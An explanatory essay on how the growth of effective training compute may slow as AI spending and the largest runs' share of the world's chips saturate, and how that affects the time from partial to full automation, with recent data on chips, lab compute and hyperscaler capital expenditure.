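# Slowing growth of effective compute as AI spending saturates, and its effect on takeoff speed

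## What are effective compute and takeoff speed?

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from being able to do some of people's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Forecasters commonly estimate it by guessing how much more computation developers would need to train the more capable system than the less capable one, and how quickly developers could get it. They measure this computation in effective compute, which combines better algorithms and more computing power into a single number.

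### From dollars to effective compute

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, often trillions of them, until its outputs fit the training data. The total arithmetic this takes is called training compute and is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, an Nvidia H100 AI chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² in a year. A dollar's worth of chip therefore yields about 10¹⁸ operations over a year at full speed. Large runs get fewer operations per dollar because the money must also cover cooling, networking, electricity and staff.

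*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as converting money into operations, and operations into performance. The first rate of conversion is hardware price-performance, measured in FLOP per dollar, and the second is algorithmic efficiency. The price-performance of machine learning chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Improvements in both rates cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

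Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than physical compute, because better algorithms are usually used to improve results rather than to reduce compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) therefore held the result fixed and counted the operations that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer, an average doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, would have made computation 11 times cheaper. Multiplying these gains gives an almost 500-fold fall in the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute required for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, though such estimates vary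 enormously.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to some base year. If today's algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, each operation today counts as ten 2020 operations. Hernandez and Brown applied the idea to the largest AI experiments from 2012 to 2018. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold over that period, and they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, which implies a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

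Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, wrote the whole chain as one identity:

> effective compute in the largest training run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Multiplying effective FLOP per FLOP by FLOP per dollar and by dollars spent gives effective FLOP. For example, if a developer spends $1 billion on a run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the run uses 10²⁷ FLOP. If its algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of the base year, the run counts as 10²⁸ effective FLOP.

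The dollars have parts of their own. Davidson separates the world's spending on compute from the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest run, and ties the spending to the size of the economy:

> dollars spent on the run = world output × share of output spent on AI compute × share of that compute used in the largest run

World output is about $100 trillion a year. If 0.1% of that is spent on AI compute and the largest run uses 1% of that compute, the run costs $1 billion, as in the example.

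The identity is an accounting simplification. It treats algorithmic efficiency as independent of the size of the training run, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale. Some of what researchers count as better algorithms is probably better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues. The identity also leaves out inference, the computation a finished model uses when it runs. A model that "thinks" for longer can match one that had more training. *GATE* estimates that replacing each order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) of training compute this way takes one to two OOMs of extra inference compute. This substitution works for only a few OOMs, so the size of the training run remains the main thing to track.

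### Why growth rates add

When quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates:

> growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent

The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, and a thousandfold increase takes a little over six years.

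The sum is exact only for continuous growth rates, which compound at every instant. A continuous rate of 40% raises a quantity by 49% over a year. Adding the ordinary yearly figures in the example (35%, 49% and 49%) gives 133%, or a factor of 2.3 a year, when the true factor is 3.0. The two kinds of rate are nearly equal when growth is slow, but not when it is as fast as in AI, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion.

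The multiple by which a quantity grows in a year can be converted into other measures of growth. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the multiple, and the doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by that rate. The growth in OOMs a year is the base-10 logarithm of the multiple. The table shows these conversions for two trends from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the example above, and an economy growing at 3%.

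| Quantity | Multiple per year | Ordinary growth | Continuous rate | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 400% | 161% | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Effective compute in the worked example | 3.0 | 200% | 110% | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 49% | 40% | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| An economy growing at 3% | 1.03 | 3% | 3% | 23 years | 0.013 |

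OOMs a year is the most convenient unit for what follows, because forecasters also state the distance to full automation in OOMs.

### Which factors have a ceiling

The full identity has five factors. Three of them (world output, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency) have no arithmetic upper limit. Physics will presumably limit hardware at some point, and *GATE* includes upper limits for both hardware and software, but the identity itself doesn't determine where those limits lie.

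The other two factors are shares, so they cannot exceed 100%, and in practice they must stop growing well before that. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the realistic maximum for a single training run at about 10% of the computation the world could perform in a year, which might mean using 30% of the world's chips for four months. Davidson also caps spending on the largest run at about 1% of world output. Both figures are debatable judgements about what an economy would tolerate, but some limit must exist.

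A rising share adds to growth only while it rises. Suppose the largest run's share of the world's AI compute triples each year, from 0.1% to 10%. This adds 0.48 OOMs a year to the growth of effective compute for about four years, or two OOMs in total, and nothing after that. Growth then slows even if no technology fails and nobody cuts a budget, though the largest run still grows as the economy, the chips and the algorithms improve. Spending saturation means that the shares have stopped rising, so AI spending can grow little faster than the economy or the chip supply from then on. Headroom is how far a share still has to rise before it saturates.

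### The largest run, a lab's compute and the world's chips

Three quantities tend to get mixed up in discussions of "AI compute", and they can grow at quite different rates.

The largest training run is the computation that goes into one model. A lab's R&D compute is everything it uses to develop models, including small experiments, synthetic data production, and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to the final training runs for its released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending in stock-market filings. The final runs' share of operations performed is probably somewhat higher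 than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The sample is only three companies, but the pattern holds even though their R&D compute budgets differed by a factor of more than twenty.

A lab uses only part of its compute for R&D, since it must also serve its customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

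Analysts measure the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the running total given uncertainty about how long new chips take to install.

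Multiplying these shares gives a rough estimate that OpenAI's final runs used between 0.5% and 0.7% of the world's running AI chips in 2025, assuming they took a tenth of its R&D spending, as in 2024. Such a lab can make its largest run bigger without anyone building new chips, by running fewer experiments, serving fewer customers, or outbidding other users of existing chips. Each of these raises the run's share of the world's compute, which leaves less room to raise it further. That room can run out quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's.

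### Partial automation, full automation and takeoff time

Davidson defines takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (partial automation) and ending when it could readily automate 100% (full automation). The takeoff time is the number of years between the two, so a faster takeoff has a shorter takeoff time.

In that definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe counts, but turning the wrench does not. The percentages weight each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means tasks that accounted for 20% of the pay.

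"Readily" means that it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that the AI can take over the task, and that they could finish this work within a year if they made it a priority.

Automating a task requires more than an AI system that can perform it. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the task now. For example, a single system that can write any email can perform the task of writing emails. But if people write a billion emails a day, the *Takeoff speeds report* explains, automating the task requires AIs that can write more than a billion equally good ones a day.

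The word "could" makes this a definition about capability. Regulation, caution or habit may keep firms from using an AI that already meets the standard, so the takeoff in economic impact might be slower than the takeoff in capability. Other writers define takeoff by economic growth or, as Nick Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*, as the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Davidson concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might be enough to meet a 5% threshold, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the world. Automating 20% would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, which would be easy to notice.

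The last term connects the two halves of the vocabulary. The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. The compute gap, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is how many times larger that requirement is than the requirement for partial automation. Divide the gap in OOMs by the growth of effective compute in OOMs a year, and the result is roughly the takeoff time:

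> takeoff time ≈ compute gap ÷ average growth of effective compute in the largest run

Davidson's best guess for the gap is four OOMs, from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. At half an OOM a year, crossing it would take eight years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2 and took about 300 times as much compute to train. If two more such jumps would be enough to cross the gap, it is about five OOMs wide. The relation between human brain size and IQ suggests about two. Neither comparison has much to do with the economic value of tasks, and Davidson allows anything from one OOM to eight.

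Spending on AI training has been growing much faster than the world economy, and it cannot do so forever. How much shorter is the takeoff if full automation arrives before that growth slows rather than after, accounting for algorithmic progress, AI's own revenue, and AI that does AI research?

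## Why would an earlier arrival mean a faster takeoff?

Full automation might need only a little more effective compute than today's largest training runs use, or it might need many OOMs more. If it needs little, it arrives soon, probably while AI spending is still growing quickly. If it needs a lot, it arrives later, probably after spending has saturated. Effective compute grows more slowly after saturation, so developers would then take longer to get from partial to full automation. The argument has five steps:

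1. Developers reach partial automation, and later full automation, when the effective compute in the largest training run passes the requirement for each.
2. Effective compute grows fast at present partly because two shares are rising: the share of world output that goes to AI compute, and the share of that compute that goes into the largest run.
3. Neither share can rise for long, and effective compute grows more slowly once they stop rising.
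4. The date of saturation depends mainly on money and chips, not on how much compute full automation happens to need.
5. Takeoff time = compute gap ÷ average growth of effective compute while developers cross the gap.

So for a compute gap of a given size, takeoff is shorter if the training requirement is low enough for developers to cross the gap before AI spending saturates.

The claim that spending will saturate at a certain date, regardless of how capable AI is by then, is the most doubtful of the five. AI that could do 20% of cognitive work would be worth trillions of dollars a year, and revenue from it might fund its successors. Forecasts of saturation usually allow for this by adding a condition, such as "unless AI becomes a huge commercial success first".

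Early arrival and fast takeoff go together here because a low training requirement causes both. If the requirement stays fixed and the gap varies, earlier arrival goes with slower takeoff, as Davidson explains in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. A wider gap slows takeoff, but it also brings partial automation sooner, so AI starts helping with AI research sooner and full automation comes earlier. In Davidson's simulations, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years. The argument from saturation therefore depends on the training requirement varying while the gap stays the same.

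### How much growth slows at saturation

The argument goes back to Bio Anchors, a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the training requirement from analogies with biological systems. Cotra was forecasting arrival dates, but Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses the same growth path to calculate takeoff times. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest run doubles every 2.5 years, a continuous rate of 28%, until it reaches 1% of US GDP, and then grows at 3%, roughly as fast as the economy. Chips and algorithms each improve at about 28% a year both before and after spending saturates, until they approach their own limits. Effective compute therefore grows by 0.36 OOMs a year before saturation and 0.26 after it, so a gap of four OOMs takes 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

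This slowdown is mild, because spending supplies only a third of the growth, and it is also distant. Bio Anchors projects that the largest training run will cost roughly $4 billion in 2030. The ceiling, one percent of US GDP, was a little over $200 billion. At 28% growth a year, spending would reach that ceiling 14 years later, in about 2044.

Davidson replaced this path with a faster one in a toy model that leaves out AI's own contribution to research. He assumed that companies and governments "wake up" to the economic value of AI before takeoff begins. Money is then plentiful, and chips limit growth. The world's supply of AI chips grows at 22% a year, a guess based partly on how long factories take to build. The largest run's share of those chips grows at about 75% a year until it can go no higher. Spending on the largest run therefore grows at 97% a year until that point and at 22% afterwards.

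| Continuous growth per year | Bio Anchors, before saturation | Bio Anchors, after | Davidson's toy model, before | Davidson's toy model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on the largest run | 28% | 3% | 97% | 22% |
| FLOP per dollar | 28% | 28% | 23%, rising | 23%, rising |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 28% | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Effective compute, in OOMs | 0.36 | 0.26 | about 0.7 | about 0.4 |

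If hardware progress did not speed up, the toy model's components would add up to 0.66 OOMs a year before saturation and 0.33 after it, so growth would halve. Davidson's figure of 0.4 after saturation is presumably higher because research spending on chips builds up during takeoff and makes them improve faster.

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) predicts a much sharper slowdown, at least in physical compute. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because developers spend more on each one. At this pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion by 2030, which "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once funding stops rising, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which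 is 1.4-fold a year. Developers would then need until about 2050 to repeat the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028.

That is a fall from 0.55 OOMs a year to 0.15, a factor of 3.7. Better algorithms would make the slowdown in effective compute smaller. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as one estimate for language models suggests, algorithms add 0.45 OOMs a year both before and after saturation. Growth in effective compute then slows from 1.0 to 0.6 OOMs a year, a factor of 1.7, which is close to the slowdown in Davidson's toy model.

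A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argues that it overstates even the slowdown in physical compute growth, because factories would keep adding capacity. If chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and chips improve 1.2-fold, growth in physical compute slows by a factor of 2.8. With the same algorithmic progress, growth in effective compute slows by a factor of about 1.6. These adjustments matter less than whether algorithms would keep improving at the old pace when researchers get less new compute for experiments.

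### A three-OOM gap before and after saturation

Suppose the compute gap is three OOMs, and effective compute grows at Davidson's two rates, 0.7 OOMs per year before spending saturates and 0.4 afterwards. Takeoff takes about 4.3 years if developers cross the whole gap before saturation, and 7.5 years if they cross it all afterwards. If takeoff begins three years before saturation, developers cover 2.1 OOMs in those three years and need another 2.25 years for the remaining 0.9, so takeoff takes about 5.3 years.

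The next table puts saturation five years from now and varies only the training requirement. All times are in years.

| Training requirement, in OOMs above today's largest run | Time until partial automation | Time until full automation | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 5.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| 6.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 8.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

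Each year of fast growth left at the start of takeoff shortens it by nine months. But the training requirement affects takeoff time only between 3.5 and 6.5 OOMs, a range exactly as wide as the gap. Above 6.5 OOMs, developers cross the whole gap at the slower speed, so takeoff would last equally long whether full automation came in 13 years or 30.

There is also a limit to how large the effect can be. Average growth during takeoff can't be higher than the fast speed or lower than the slow one, so:

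> longest takeoff ÷ shortest takeoff = (gap ÷ slow speed) ÷ (gap ÷ fast speed) = fast speed ÷ slow speed

Saturation lengthens takeoff by the same factor whatever the size of the gap. If effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year before saturation and 0.4 after, takeoff takes 1.75 times as long after saturation, so a four-year takeoff becomes a seven-year one. With the speeds in Bio Anchors, the factor is only 1.4. Uncertainty about the gap matters far more, since Davidson's range of one to eight OOMs changes takeoff time by a factor of eight.

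### Headroom

Developers can keep up the faster speed only while the largest training run can still take a larger share of the world's chips. In the toy model, that rising share adds about 0.3 OOMs a year, which is the difference between the two speeds. Crossing a three-OOM gap entirely at the faster speed takes 4.3 years, so it uses 1.3 OOMs of this headroom. If only one OOM is available, the headroom runs out after 3.3 years and takeoff lasts five years.

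Whenever headroom runs out during takeoff, the calculation becomes simpler:

> takeoff time = (compute gap − headroom at the start) ÷ slow speed

Davidson estimates a takeoff of about eight years this way. The gap is four OOMs. A rising share of chips covers one of them, and the other three take 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year. With no headroom, all four would take ten years at that rate. Saturating before takeoff instead of during it therefore lengthens takeoff by a third in Davidson's central case, compared with the maximum of 75% that the two speeds would allow.

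The amount of headroom depends on the date. Drew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated for the *Takeoff speeds report* how much the world's chips could compute in a year of non-stop use. His estimate was about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for stand-alone graphics chips, and ten times as much with the processors in phones and other devices included. If a single run can use at most a tenth of this, the ceiling was between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest publicly known run in mid-2022 used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which left three to four OOMs of headroom.

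Davidson expected most of this headroom to disappear by 2030, leaving one to two orders of magnitude (OOMs), because spending on the largest training run would grow about 400-fold while the stock of chips grew only fivefold. A takeoff that begins before 2030 would therefore start with one to three OOMs of headroom, and a later one with one to two. Even in this model, where spending rises in response to AI's success rather than on a fixed schedule, a late takeoff tends to have less room for fast growth.

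Headroom has probably shrunk sooner than Davidson expected. If OpenAI's final training runs used 0.5% to 0.7% of the world's running AI chips in 2025, they could grow 14- to 20-fold, or 1.2 to 1.3 OOMs, before reaching a 10% ceiling. The true headroom is somewhat larger, because several models shared that compute, but it is already within the range Davidson gave for 2030.

The speed at which developers use up headroom matters as much as the amount. Davidson roughly estimates that the share of AI chips in the largest run grew tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. He expects slower growth in future because spreading one run over many more chips is a hard engineering problem. But the *Takeoff speeds report* also considers a case in which one large buyer makes a deal with TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, or with Nvidia, which designs them. The buyer takes most of a year's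 output and makes the largest run 100 times bigger.

If two OOMs of headroom were used in a year, effective compute would grow by about 2.4 OOMs that year instead of 0.4, making the ratio of the two speeds six rather than 1.75. A gap of two OOMs would take ten months to cross, compared with five years after saturation. The effect would be smaller for a wider gap. A four-OOM gap would still take five years, because the headroom would run out after the first year. The headroom in 2025 was also less than two OOMs, since a buyer could have made the largest run perhaps 20 times bigger before hitting the 10% ceiling, but not 100 times.

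One way to prevent such a jump is to scale up training runs before AI becomes very capable, so that little headroom remains when takeoff begins. Davidson doesn't recommend this, because larger runs might alert investors to AI's potential and bring full automation forward by many years, leaving less time for work on safety.

The post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that spending early could make takeoff faster. In its model, AI capability is the sum of three logarithms, for investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and an "explosive takeoff" begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. Developers who spend more early reach this level after less hardware and software progress, so more of that progress is still to come. They also own a bigger computer, so they can run more copies of an AI researcher. Using up the investment headroom three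 times as fast before takeoff raises the peak speed from 24 to 52 OOMs a year, though these numbers are only illustrative. Spending early doesn't change the peak if investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the post's takeoff begins at around 90% automation, close to where Davidson's ends. Early spending could slow the approach to full automation and still make growth faster afterward. A commenter objects that the post treats investment headroom as fixed, when it doubles every couple of years as chip output grows, so using it early gives it less time to grow. The correction is fair, but most of the post's result comes from the extra AI researchers that the bigger computer can run. Without them in the model, the same early spending raises peak growth only from 25.5 to 28 OOMs a year.

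### A low training requirement also narrows the gap

Davidson gives another reason, besides spending, to expect an early arrival and a fast takeoff to go together, and it would hold even if effective compute always grew at the same rate. AI can't yet readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, so the whole compute gap must lie above today's largest training run. If full automation needs only three OOMs more compute than that run, the gap must be smaller than three OOMs.

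Davidson's best guess for the gap is four OOMs, but in the *Takeoff speeds report* it falls to between two and three if full automation needs only 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and rises to between five and six if it needs 10³⁸ or more. At the high end, full automation probably requires compute-intensive training on tasks that take weeks or months, but much of the work in the economy may not, so partial automation could come long before full automation.

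Suppose that easy AI has a gap of 2.5 OOMs, which developers cross before saturation, and hard AI has a gap of 5.5 OOMs, which they cross after it. Takeoff lasts 3.6 years for easy AI and 13.8 years for hard AI, nearly four times as long. The larger gap accounts for a factor of 2.2, and the slower growth of effective compute accounts for the other 1.75. A forecaster who adjusts the gap for the training requirement, and then attributes the whole correlation between arrival date and takeoff speed to saturation, would overstate the effect of saturation by a factor of about two.

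Some of the effect attributed to saturation may also come from slower hardware progress. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* mentions that chips may improve more slowly by the time of a late takeoff, as the current technology nears its limits. That would lengthen late takeoffs even if spending kept growing.

### "This decade or bust"

Saturation also affects when full automation is likely to arrive. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel summed up the odds on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "this decade or bust", a phrase Leopold Aschenbrenner had used as a heading in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Patel uses "bust" to mean a sharp drop in the yearly probability of AGI. Training compute has been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argues that limits on chips, power and the share of GDP spent on training each rule out this pace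 beyond 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where he expects the easy gains to be gone too.

Suppose the training requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten OOMs. The largest training run covers 7% of that range each year at the pre-saturation speed of 0.7 OOMs a year, and 4% at the later speed of 0.4. If saturation comes after 3.5 OOMs and full automation hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in the following year is 6%, compared with 11% at the old speed. The chance falls by a factor of 1.75, the same ratio that limits the effect on takeoff time.

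This decline is real but falls short of a collapse. It would be steeper only if algorithmic progress slowed as well, or if the training requirement were especially likely to lie just above today's largest runs. In the extreme case where algorithms contribute nothing, Nesov's figures for physical compute imply a 3.7-fold drop. Patel's own essay gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work, which leaves half of the probability after the slowdown has begun.

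A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, replied below the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. The co-author predicts that algorithmic progress will speed up once AI can outperform the best human programmers, and again when AI can do all of AI research. Advances that seem likely to come in 2032 would then come years earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes a similar feedback loop that might fit three to five years of progress into less than one. Either would more than make up for the end of spending growth. But developers must first build an AI good enough to start the loop, and if they haven't done so by the time spending saturates, their progress toward it will be slower too.

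Even without such a loop, the decline would probably be gradual. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* points out that developers take time to learn how to use much larger computers, and that algorithmic progress wouldn't slow as soon as compute did. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, this commenter wouldn't expect AI progress to be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. A takeoff that began at saturation would then have two or three years of nearly full-speed growth. With a three-OOM gap, the takeoff would last five or six years instead of 7.5.

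## How fast are AI spending and training compute growing now?

The physical compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 OOMs, according to figures that Epoch AI updated in November 2026. In Davidson's toy model, effective compute also grows by 0.7 OOMs a year before saturation, but that figure includes gains from better algorithms.

### The largest training runs

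The fivefold figure is for models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. The compute used to train such models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth for the most notable AI models since 2010 slightly lower, at 4.1-fold a year.

The cost of these runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 125%. Spending on the largest run grows at 97% in Davidson's toy model, even after companies and governments have "woken up" to AI, and at 28% in Bio Anchors.

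Both trends are based mostly on older models, because Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The largest training run with a public estimate is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If growth has stayed on trend since July 2025, the largest run of December 2026 used about ten times as much, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Enough hardware exists to train a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If each H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and the data centre runs at 30% of peak, it could finish the training in a little over four months. It is not publicly known whether any developer has used that much compute to train one model.

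A lab's total compute is easier to estimate than the compute used in a single training run. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts these figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year, then dividing the power by what each type of chip draws in a standard server. This gives about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible hourly prices gives a broadly similar answer.

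Other labs disclose less. Google DeepMind shares its parent company's chips with cloud customers and other Google products, so Epoch AI's 90% interval for its compute at the end of 2025 is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Estimating a lab's largest training run from its total compute also requires an assumption about how the lab divides that compute. The best evidence for this is that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Estimates of how fast the largest run has grown since early 2025 are therefore inferences, and could be substantially wrong.

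### The world's chips, and what a dollar buys

Chip sales are better documented. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from company earnings, analysts' figures and media reports, and the top of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and it roughly tripled in 2025.

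Sales have since grown more slowly than the total. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will slow to the same rate, because recent chips make up nearly all of the total. This may already be happening. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth at 2.6-fold over a year.

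Part of this growth comes from better chips. For each quarter since 2023, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold and divided it by what the buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

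Three years of data that end in a burst are a weak basis for a trend, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year. But a longer comparison supports the higher figure of roughly 50%, since Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. All of these figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads may have gained less.

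If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much as the year before, spending on chips must be growing by about 68% a year. Spending in the chip buyers' accounts is growing at almost exactly this rate.

### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have the largest capital expenditure on data centres, which they build partly for their own AI and partly to rent out to labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

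Published totals differ because the companies define capital expenditure differently. For 2025, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion for the four firms other than Oracle, while Goldman's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) gives about $410 billion. Much of the difference presumably comes from finance leases, which let a company acquire equipment and pay for it over the equipment's life. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts cash spending and new finance leases from all five companies' filings, and finds growth of about 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

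The totals in the next table include finance leases where possible. The five-firm totals for 2022 and 2025 come from Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time*, and the four-firm totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2023 figure is Epoch AI's trend extended backwards from 2025. The chip column adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip spending, which exclude servers and buildings.

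| Year | Capital expenditure, five firms | Capital expenditure without Oracle | World spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $162 billion | – | – |
| 2023 | about $150 billion | – | $39 billion |
| 2024 | – | $251 billion | $120 billion |
| 2025 | $448 billion | $416 billion | $196 billion |
| 2026, expected | up to $828 billion | $720–740 billion | – |
| 2027, forecast | – | $1,040 billion | – |

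Spending was roughly flat in 2023, even as the AI chip market took off, so companies must at first have paid for AI chips partly by buying less of other things. The four firms' total then rose by 66% in 2025, and their guidance for 2026 implies a further rise of 73% to 78%. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the figure of $828 billion for five technology giants, the fifth presumably being Oracle. This exceeds the $770 billion that Epoch AI's trend gave for 2026, although company statements and analysts' projections were at first below the trend.

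Spending grew even faster in the latest quarter. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four firms spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Microsoft figures in the next table are the four-firm totals minus the other three firms' spending.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth over a year | Guidance for 2026 in January | Guidance for 2026 in October |
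|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about 30% | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft had expected to spend $175 billion, but cut the figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Not all of the companies' spending buys computing power. Amazon's total includes warehouses. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical spending in the quarter into servers and networking, and the rest into data centres.

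Nvidia's sales have also accelerated. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres. Revenue had doubled in a year, whereas Epoch AI had estimated that Nvidia's AI sales had usually grown about 70% a year since the 2023 surge.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Analysts' average forecast for the four firms that year is $1.04 trillion, according to a note from the investment bank Jefferies covered by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That would be growth of about 42%. The analyst firm TrendForce expects a similar slowdown for a wider group of nine American and Chinese companies, from 106% growth in 2026 to 60% in 2027,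 according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

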